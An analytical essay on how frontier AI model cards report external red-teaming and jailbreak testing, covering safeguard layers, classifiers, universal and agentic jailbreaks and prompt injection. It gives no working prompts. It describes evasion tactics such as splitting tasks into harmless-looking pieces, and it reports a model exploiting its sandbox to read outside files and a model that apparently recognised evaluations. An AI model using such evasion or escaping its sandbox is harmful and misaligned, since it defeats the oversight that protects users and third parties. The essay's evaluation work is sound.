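# How frontier model cards report external red-teaming and jailbreak results, and what weight they should carry in release decisions

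## Model cards, safeguards and the kinds of jailbreak

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks it carries. Anthropic and OpenAI call theirs "system cards", while Google keeps the older name. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes these cards as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Cards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually also cover external red-teaming, in which people outside the company try to make the model or its protections fail.

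Model cards were originally much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed "short (one to two page) records" to accompany trained models. They worried about systems that worked well on average but badly for some people, such as the commercial face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT. A card would state the model's intended uses and break down its performance by group, such as age or skin type. Their two sample cards described a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. None of the nine headings they suggested concerns users who deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The nearest is a line for out-of-scope uses, which they compared to the warning labels on food and toys.

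Unlike a smile detector, a frontier model can do many tasks, such as writing software, discussing virology and operating a web browser, and its card can run to more than 200 pages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) has chapters on weapons and autonomy risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, attacks on agents, the model's own conduct and welfare, and its capabilities. The two are the same underlying model, released to the public as Fable 5 with extra safeguards and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. The robustness tests of the cyber safeguards take up about five pages of the card. Cards also change after publication. Anthropic revised this one two days after the launch, and OpenAI added material on safeguards to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) a day after it first appeared.

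### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are the measures meant to stop misuse: the model's trained refusals, separate systems that block dangerous content, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. Developers combine them because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth". To see how the safeguards work together on a harmless request, suppose the owner of a small web shop gives Fable 5 the code for the shop's login page and asks it to look for weaknesses that an ordinary scanning tool would also find.

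Refusal is the layer inside the model. In training, the model learns to decline plainly dangerous requests, such as one for ransomware. The login page is not plainly dangerous, so the model would go ahead.

Developers surround the model with classifiers, automated systems that check a conversation or the model's internal activity and block what looks dangerous. For cybersecurity, Anthropic runs two in sequence. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it works). Whatever it flags goes to a separate language model, and the results from both determine whether to block. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model identifies which kind of threat, if any, a response poses and blocks high-risk responses.

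The shop owner may well trigger the classifier at this point. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited (ransomware, sabotage of power grids); high-risk dual use (developing exploits); low-risk dual use (finding weaknesses that other tools can already find); and benign (debugging, managing patches). "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic allows many low-risk dual-use requests but still blocks a large fraction as what it calls a "safety margin". It knows that most requests in the margin are innocent, but a stricter classifier misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

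If the classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, the shop owner still gets an answer, but from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice tells the user so. According to the card, programmers who call the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, get a block and a stated reason by default. They can switch the fallback on. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, puts the share of sessions in which the safeguards trigger at under 5% on average. That share depends on a setting that Anthropic can change. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

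Account monitoring works on a longer timescale, so it can catch patterns that no single question would reveal, such as hundreds of probing questions about other people's websites from one account. When an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI sends it to automated review and in some cases to human reviewers, who can restrict, suspend or ban it. Access limits instead loosen the rules for people who can show who they are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders help that GPT-5.5 withholds from everyone else. Anthropic runs comparable verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Organisations can apply through them for the less restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

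An attack can get past one layer and be stopped by the next. In OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.5, expert attackers got the model itself to fail, but the classifier then caught the serious cases. A card may therefore report either a failure of the model or a failure of the launch configuration (the exact combination of model and safeguards that the public receives), and these are different findings.

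### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards to obtain help the model should withhold. OpenAI's definition covers only prompts that are "adversarial or out-of-distribution", where out-of-distribution means unlike those in the model's training data. Anthropic also counts custom harnesses, which are programs that feed a model tasks and run its tools, and pipelines in which several models work together. Anthropic's broader definition seems better for models that can carry out long technical tasks, because a serious attacker is likely to write software as well as prompts.

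What counts as a jailbreak is open to argument. Anthropic does not count tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, and it publishes those instructions itself. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of the model. Part of the difficulty is that the classifier blocks some content only as a safety margin, so an attacker who extracts it has got past a safeguard but gained almost nothing. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the developer to decide which of its own blocks mattered.

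In a prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the address book to a stranger. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the people at risk are third parties, such as the owners of a network the user wants to break into.

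Developers test resistance to harmful requests and to prompt injection separately. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 measures resistance to known injection attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. Known attacks are easier to stop than new ones. Anthropic has put prompt injection in a chapter on agentic safety, apart from harmful requests, with its own external red-teaming and bounty. Both kinds of testing are called red-teaming, but a good result against prompt injection is little evidence that a model will refuse to help with bioweapons.

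### Single answers, conversations and agents

Attacks also differ in how long they have to keep working. A single-turn attack is one message. In its single-turn tests for Fable 5, Anthropic sends the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measures the share of responses that do not help with the harm.

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can start a conversation innocently, see how the model responds, and push from there. To simulate this, Anthropic's policy experts write a character with a goal and tactics, and a Claude model plays that character against the model under test. The conversation counts as a pass only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Shortly before GPT-5.4, OpenAI also switched to a multi-turn test, built from red-teaming exercises, because the old benchmark had become too easy.

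In an agentic attack, the attacker wants the model to complete a task as well as give answers. The model works over many steps with tools, running code or using a browser. The cyber tasks that Anthropic set its testers ranged from a few tool calls to extended interactions, and included exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware. These attacks are harder to sustain, since a classifier that misses the opening request may still catch a later step. They are also the attacks that can do damage at scale, so Anthropic weighted the training data of its cyber classifiers towards long agentic tasks. Attackers can try to avoid detection by splitting the job into small pieces that each look harmless. Anthropic's own automated attacker does this, with up to 400 turns per attempt, and can go back and try again after a block.

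### What "universal" means

Jailbreaks also differ in how far they carry over from one request to another. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to do one harmful thing, while a universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works across most or all of a domain. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe because it yields accurate harmful information consistently, over the many exchanges that a real project would need. Getting a chatbot to make one toxic remark does not show that capability. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because an attacker can reuse the same technique at every step of an attack instead of having to find a new one each time.

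The main sources all use the term "universal jailbreak" differently. Anthropic uses it for a jailbreak that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". OpenAI applies it to a technique that, in UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, classes a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains of misuse.

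A technique that works on six out of ten cyber requests meets Anthropic's wording, if "most" means more than half, but misses FAR.AI's threshold. One that works on eight out of ten meets both, yet is still weaker than what UK AISI found on GPT-5.5. The list of requests matters as much as the threshold. In UK AISI's test, "all queries" meant all the queries on the developer's list. It is easier for a technique to work on every request in a short list of similar requests than in a long and varied one, so two cards that both report no universal jailbreak may have ruled out different things.

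Anthropic has since partly moved away from the yes-or-no question. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity scores breadth by how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on, and gives zero to a technique that works on only a single vulnerability. A graded measure is more accurate, although the score still depends on which tasks the testers try.

### Who the outside testers are

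Government institutes tend to get the most freedom in how they test. The two that appear most often are UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For Fable 5, Anthropic gave UK AISI the final launch version of the cyber safeguards and let its staff test them as they saw fit. UK AISI also received early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in development, to measure what the model could do. CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the revised ones from late June. Anthropic has since promised to give US government partners access to models and safeguards before broad release, and to have its own technical staff work alongside the evaluators.

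Such access depends on the developer's goodwill. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, September 2026) describes the first time UK AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release.

Specialist firms work to a narrower brief. Anthropic hired outside vendors, including Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE, and asked them to complete a set of example tasks that the safeguards should block. They did most of their testing on a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than on Fable 5 itself. The firms bring skill and several days of concentrated effort, but they attack what the client gives them.

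Bounty participants are the largest group of testers and have the least access. In a bug bounty, a company pays anyone who finds a flaw. Anthropic ran one for Fable 5's safeguards with Gray Swan, a security company that hosts such contests. It included a public competition against Opus 4.8 with similar protections and a private one against Fable 5. Participants could write their own system prompt, use extra tools, including other AI models, and send several prompts per attempt. They had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block, as a patient criminal using a script might. Since the summer, Anthropic has also accepted reports of possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws.

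Researchers can also test a model without an invitation, as FAR.AI did. They work with ordinary customer access, usually after release, so they attack the product the public uses.

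## What to look for in a card, and what the main developers report

Some cards give an outside test its own section, while others give it half a sentence. Either way, a reader who wants to judge a release needs the same facts:

- who the testers were, since a named organisation can confirm or correct the developer's account;
- who paid them and who chose the methods, because testers who depend on the developer have a reason to go easy on it;
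- what access they had, as someone who can script thousands of attempts will find things that a person typing into an app will miss;
- which version of the model they attacked and which safeguards were running, because the result applies only to that combination;
- which domains and tasks they covered, since safeguards that hold in cybersecurity may fail in biology;
- how long they worked and how many attempts they made, because finding nothing in an afternoon means little;
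- what counted as a success, as one forbidden sentence and a completed attack can both go down as a "jailbreak";
- what they found, including partial successes;
- what the developer changed afterwards, since an unrepaired flaw is still there at launch;
- whether anyone attacked again after the repair, because a fix can stop one prompt and leave the technique working;
- whose words the card prints, since a developer's summary can drop the tester's reservations.

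### A worked example: biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives most of these facts. SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risk, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November. SecureBio had a week with them before delivering its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI had four days with that report before the public release on 17 November.

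OpenAI provided several variants built on the same checkpoint. One had its biology classifiers switched off. Another, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had no biological safeguards, either in the model or around it. Others had the full production safeguards. Testers can compare the variants to tell which layer of safeguards is effective.

The most important result came from a benchmark in which an agent tries to get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. With the classifiers off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. Sometimes the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one but kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio judged that the substitution lowered the direct risk but that the help could still transfer to harmful sequences.

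After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request on the benchmark with the classifiers still off. The variants with production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so someone who saw only that 100% figure would have missed that the underlying model had almost stopped refusing. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important because attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. The retest is good evidence that OpenAI repaired the behaviour SecureBio had found, but weaker evidence about similar requests outside the benchmark.

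SecureBio writes that it kept control of the methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. It also used a benchmark called BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and whether it answers harmless ones. Both tests are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the hazardous questions but be useless to biologists.

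The same report also contains results that do not measure safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refusals from that score, so it reflects the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public can get from the model.

Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of result, especially in news coverage. UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated corporate network in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of hacking ability but no evidence about whether an outsider could jailbreak the public version.

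### Printed, paraphrased or published separately

A developer can print a tester's own text in the card, paraphrase it, or leave the tester to publish a separate report.

Printing the tester's own text keeps the tester's reservations next to the findings, although the developer still decides where the passage goes and what surrounds it. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) section-by-section review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a numbered section for a capabilities report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Quotation marks, or a "we" that plainly means the tester, are better signs that the tester wrote the text than the tester's name in a heading, which may introduce the developer's own summary.

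Paraphrased test results are harder to check. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and a programme of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The overview says OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier test periods and attacked the model again with its latest automated attackers. But it doesn't separate what staff found from what outside testers found, and "rigorous" is OpenAI's judgement of its own programme.

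Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 has a similar gap. Anthropic reports that during external testing "a partner" saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment it ran in) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it "for transparency". The disclosure is welcome, but the summary does not name the partner, so readers cannot ask the partner whether it agrees with the rating.

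A separate report solves that problem but arrives later. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the launch. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had meanwhile written in the overview of the GPT-6.2 card that both models had become easier to jailbreak and that it had therefore changed which high-risk requests they refuse. OpenAI's statement has no figure or date, whereas SecureBio gives both for its own finding. The two accounts may overlap, but they do not necessarily describe the same event, because SecureBio measured refusals on a fixed benchmark with the classifiers off, not resistance to deliberate jailbreaks.

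Separate publication also gives critics evidence they can use to challenge the developer's conclusions. Days before the Fable 5.2 launch, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomy risk.

### Anthropic, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

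When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its headline result was that internal and external testers had found no universal jailbreak. CyberScoop noted that the company did not specify whether they had found partial ones. SC Media reported that over 1,000 hours of red-teaming had produced a handful of successful jailbreaks. Both accounts are consistent with the headline result. Launch announcements tend to present true results in the most favourable way, which is a good reason to read the model card as well.

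SC Media also reported two results from Anthropic's own tests. Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. Against an automated attacker, the attack success rate was 5.4%, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, "sometimes as simple as encrypting files on a remote server", and said it had seen no successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic ones. The passage is clear by the standards of the list above because it gives a result, a comparison and a description of the tasks. However, a hurried reader could mistake these internal tests for external red-teaming because the two kinds appear close together.

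According to the card's summary, the safeguards mattered so much because Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without them. Because of the fallback to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 performs about as well as that model on cyber tasks, so its modest cyber scores largely measure the classifiers. If an attacker gets past the classifiers, the relevant scores are those for Mythos 5.

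Anthropic changed the headline claim for version 5.1, in September. In its summary, the company reports that testers found no "critical severity jailbreak", using a severity scale it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. This claim can't be compared directly with the old one, because a severity grade reflects other factors besides a technique's breadth, such as how much harm it makes possible. Publishing the scale is an improvement, because readers can look up what the grade means. However, the claim covers only the top grade, and a decision-maker would also want to know how many findings fell into each lower grade.

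The outside testers also changed. UK AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but it reappears in the 5.2 card, in a section that Mowshowitz lists under alignment, the chapter on the model's own conduct. METR's section is in the chapter on catastrophic risk. Neither placement suggests that the testers tried to break the safeguards, so their involvement should not be counted as outside evidence that Fable 5.2 resists jailbreaks.

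Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, puts the card at 264 pages, so it helps to check which product each result concerns. A score for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, is a poor guide to what the public can extract from Fable 5.2.

One of the card's biology exercises looks alarming by one measure and reassuring by another. It tested the model's usefulness to experts, not its safeguards. In one scenario, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet no report from the exercise had ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher score would have crossed its threshold. The complaint is fair and applies equally to jailbreak tests, because a developer that names the failing score in advance has less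 room to explain away a bad result.

### OpenAI, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The GPT-5.5 card included a serious outside finding, UK AISI's universal cyber jailbreak. OpenAI gives its own automation most of the credit for what it did next. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations and extended its coverage of universal jailbreaks "found through intensive automated red-teaming". Automated attackers can work at a scale that no institute can match, but their designers choose where they search, and a developer's account of its own attackers cannot replace independent testing.

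With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI turned to the model's trained refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

OpenAI's 8.5% and Anthropic's 5.4% for Fable 5 measure different things, so they don't show that the two products are about equally hard to jailbreak. Anthropic counted successes by an attacker that could adapt and try again after a block, while OpenAI counted the model's refusals on a set of requests that OpenAI had chosen. A classifier may still block a request that the model fails to refuse, and an adaptive attacker may break a model that refuses nearly everything on a fixed list. Each figure is useful for comparing a developer's models with one another, provided the test stays the same.

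OpenAI does not always report its jailbreak tests in the same form. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, which are fixed prompts, and multi-turn ones. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published five weeks later, lists only the multi-turn tests under its jailbreak heading. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in late October to cover GPT-6.1 Terra, has a jailbreak heading with no subdivisions. The tests themselves may not have changed, but before comparing results across these documents, readers should check that they come from the same prompts and the same kind of attack.

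The GPT-6 Astra card also shows outside testers working mainly on questions other than misuse. It has alignment sections for UK AISI and for Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception in AI systems. Another UK AISI section covers monitorability, meaning how well overseers can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. These substantial contributions concern what the model does of its own accord, and they don't show how it behaves when a user tries to misuse it.

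In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI moved the jailbreak results from a chapter on robustness to the safeguards part of its assessment of severe risks. They fit better there because the argument for releasing the model rests heavily on its safeguards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. The card also includes a change log, which helps later readers work out what it contained on launch day.

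In September, OpenAI claimed a large gain in robustness for GPT-6 Astra, but ten weeks later it reported a regression. Mowshowitz praises the company for stating this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. The reversal shows that a new model is not necessarily as resistant as its predecessor, so a developer that relies on earlier red-teaming needs to show that the results still hold.

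OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being evaluated. Such a model could refuse more often in testing than in ordinary use, which is another reason to check whether testers used realistic tasks.

The biology part of the card also mixes outside and internal work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) covers tests that OpenAI calls internal and exploratory, as well as one by Sequitur Research, which asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. All of these tests measure capability, so Sequitur's is not red-teaming even though an outside group ran it.

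### xAI, Google and DeepSeek

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) assesses malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Its jailbreak tests use single-turn templates, which are fixed wordings placed around a harmful request. Templates are easy to rerun and good for catching old weaknesses, but they reveal little about how the model handles an attacker who adapts over a conversation. Third parties, whom xAI does not name, tested an early checkpoint. Grok 4.20 runs in single-agent or multi-agent mode, so readers should check which mode a result covers.

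xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, for a later model, puts cyber capabilities and safeguards together in one chapter. That chapter begins with CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. A high score there means that the model is more capable and the safeguards have more to hold back, so the capability scores and the safeguard results in the chapter need opposite readings.

A commenter on a review by Mowshowitz could not see why Google's card for Gemini 3 left its outside testing institutions unnamed. The commenter argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer. This would take a developer little effort. Testers would only need to confirm that the test took place as described, without endorsing the launch.

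DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports even less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists "None" under biology and chemistry for DeepSeek R1. This gap is more serious because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring. That leaves only the refusals trained into the model, and users can train those away.

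The table brings these records together. Its entries for Google and DeepSeek cover models from 2025, not Gemini 4 or the Chinese models of 2026.

| Model | Outside testing on record | What a reader still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | METR on capabilities; UK AISI in the alignment chapter | Which outsiders attacked the public safeguards, for how long and with what result |
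| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio on biology, with dates, variants, fix and retest; Sequitur Research on laboratory work; UK AISI on alignment and, with safeguards off, on hacking | How far jailbreak resistance fell, and how much of it OpenAI restored |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Unnamed third parties, on an early checkpoint | Who they were, and whether their findings hold for the released version in both modes |
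| Gemini 3 (2025) | Unnamed institutions | Who they were, and whether they accept Google's account |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | No biological or chemical evaluations of any kind, according to the Future of Life Institute | Whether anyone tested the model for these risks before release |

### Studies and standards of disclosure

In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute tries to record systematically what developers disclose. The July 2025 edition covers one model from each of seven companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. For each area of risk, the institute notes whether the developer reported any evaluations, how detailed the report was, whether the results came with human or AI baselines, and whether the developer classified the risk under its own safety framework.

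The ratings are in words rather than points. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus received "high level of detail" for biology and chemistry, with more than ten evaluations over 16 pages, including expert red-teaming by the consultancy Deloitte. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro received "moderate". The institute's November edition covers method in more detail, describing the tools and environment a model had in its cyber tests and, in one case, listing an external assessment by the security firm Pattern Labs.

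This is a helpful guide to who publishes what, but it has two limits for anyone interested in jailbreaks. It focuses on what models can do, so a developer could earn a high rating while revealing almost nothing about whether its safeguards hold. It also rewards detail, even when the test described is easy.

The AI Evaluator Forum has issued a standard for testers, AEF-1, which sets out expectations for transparent independent assessments. SecureBio aims to follow it, and its full technical report includes a review of the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment against the standard. The obvious weakness is that SecureBio is reviewing its own work, but readers can check the review against the rest of the report, whereas a phrase like "external jailbreak testing" gives them too little to check.

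## Was the released version the one that was tested?

Outside testers usually start before a model is ready for release. The developer then keeps adjusting the model and its safeguards, partly because of what the testers find, so the public may receive a combination that nobody outside the company has attacked. Even if the late changes are all improvements, anyone who relies on a test needs to know how much the released version differs from the tested one.

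### The unverified fix in GPT-5.5

UK AISI's red-teamers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, even in agentic settings. The time it took depended heavily on the red-teamers' skill and on what OpenAI let them see.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. But the version that UK AISI received had a configuration issue, so the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI gave the same account. OpenAI does not say what the issue was or whether it tried to send a corrected version before launch.

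The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every query, but OpenAI does not mention whether its account monitoring was running during the test. That monitoring might have caught a real attacker who spent hours triggering blocks. The finding is therefore a little narrower than a heading in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which describes the jailbreak as bypassing "every safeguard".

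OpenAI also ran separate campaigns in which other outside experts attacked the cyber safeguards, some of them with long agentic tasks. OpenAI says the safeguards deployed at launch stopped every "verified high-severity" jailbreak these experts had found. This statement comes shortly after the card's account of UK AISI's test, so a reader skimming the card could mistake it for the final outcome of that test.

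UK AISI's result is strong evidence that the safeguards it attacked had a vulnerability that let through everything on OpenAI's list. It is not evidence about the launched product, because OpenAI changed the safeguards before launch. Those changes may have fixed the vulnerability, or a small change to the attack may have been enough to get past them.

The main strength of OpenAI's statement about the other experts is that it concerns the launched product. But it covers only jailbreaks from their campaigns that had been verified and rated as high severity. The card covers UK AISI's test under a separate heading. OpenAI probably tried UK AISI's jailbreak on the final configuration, since that was the obvious thing to do, but its account of the test contains no such result.

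OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews severe risks, found the cyber safeguards sufficient based on an internal version of this material. The group had no outside confirmation that the most serious known jailbreak had been fixed. OpenAI could have obtained it fairly easily, because UK AISI already had a working attack, and retrying it on a correctly configured version would have taken far less effort than inventing it.

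### Later tests by UK AISI

There is no sign that UK AISI has published results from a retest of GPT-5.5's safeguards. No post title on its blog up to 26 October 2026 mentions one, though it may have done one privately.

The closest evidence concerns the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes several rounds in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. These also appeared to leave its hacking ability intact, whereas some jailbreaks impair a model so much that its help becomes useless.

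By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. The card adds that UK AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar ones. This disclosure is more useful than the one for GPT-5.5 because it includes the tester's expectations as well as the developer's response.

These rounds do not show whether the GPT-5.5 fix worked, because GPT-5.6 was a new model with an extra layer of classifiers. But the fix probably would not have held for long. UK AISI defeated the more heavily protected GPT-5.6 in every round, so it could probably have found another way through GPT-5.5 as well.

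### Known attacks and new ones

When software engineers change a program, they rerun old tests to check that earlier faults have not come back. They call this regression testing, and AI developers now do the same with old jailbreaks. This is worth doing because retraining a model can undo an earlier fix without anyone noticing.

The weakness of retesting known jailbreaks is that a developer can always reach a perfect score. Suppose testers find twelve jailbreaks. The developer can keep repairing the safeguards and rerunning the twelve until all of them fail. At launch, it can truthfully report that the safeguards block every known jailbreak, regardless of how many remain undiscovered.

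Two outside groups attacked the same final version of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which allows an unusually direct comparison of old attacks with new ones. One group, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none. UK AISI built its own attack and within a few hours got answers to single-turn questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The two groups may have used different questions, but the first result alone would have badly misled a reader about how well the safeguards resisted a new attack.

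An old attack can also be adapted to work against later safeguards. While the safeguards were at an earlier stage, Trajectory Labs, one of the firms Anthropic hired, found a way to get the model's help exploiting a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. Adapting the attack to the launch configuration took five days, and then it worked again. If Anthropic had only replayed the original version, it would probably have counted the attack as blocked.

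OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show how complete a repair can look. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on the hacking benchmark CyberGym. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, an attacker using the jailbreak completed 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after further repairs. But OpenAI limits the 0% result to "this attack", and UK AISI's jailbreaks of the same model show why that limit matters.

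For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports old, altered and new attacks separately. Regression tests found no material loss of protection against the old jailbreaks it reran, and the old cyber jailbreaks led to no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development. Systematic variations on known attacks also produced no successful exploits. OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found additional jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development. It added mitigations and continued testing them. Testing variations is better than only replaying old attacks because it catches fixes that block only one wording, but it did not reveal the jailbreaks that OpenAI found by searching for new techniques.

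The best-known robustness figure for Astra, its refusal of 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from a fixed set of prompts rather than from these regression tests. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI mentions them within a few lines of each other in its pre-launch announcement. Attacker models wrote the prompts after OpenAI had instructed them to get past GPT models. The prompts targeted earlier models, so OpenAI notes that those models' low scores are to be expected, and part of the difference between 59% and 91.5% comes from the way OpenAI built the test.

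The effect is easier to see in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of one set of high-risk prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's result does not show that it helped with 94% of the dangerous biology questions that real users asked.

Some of Astra's improvement is probably still real. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that could adapt during a conversation and were quite different from those in its training. But OpenAI ran both tests on the model without its production safeguards, so neither result describes the released product.

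### Testing on a stand-in

Much of the outside testing for Claude Fable 5 took place on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. In the bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts targeted Opus 4.8 and 2,000 targeted Fable 5. Presumably one reason was that a public contest on Fable 5 would have given strangers access to a powerful unreleased model.

How much we can learn about Fable 5 from a result on Opus 4.8 depends on which parts the two systems share. In the public bounty, Anthropic used the same second-stage classifier on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. If an attacker finds a wording that this classifier misclassifies as harmless on Opus 4.8, it will probably misclassify the same wording on Fable 5.

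The probe, however, reads the model's internal activations, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8, using the same data as for Fable 5's. OpenAI, which uses similar classifiers, explains that activation patterns differ from one model to another, so each model needs its own classifier. Two probes with the same training data may still make different mistakes.

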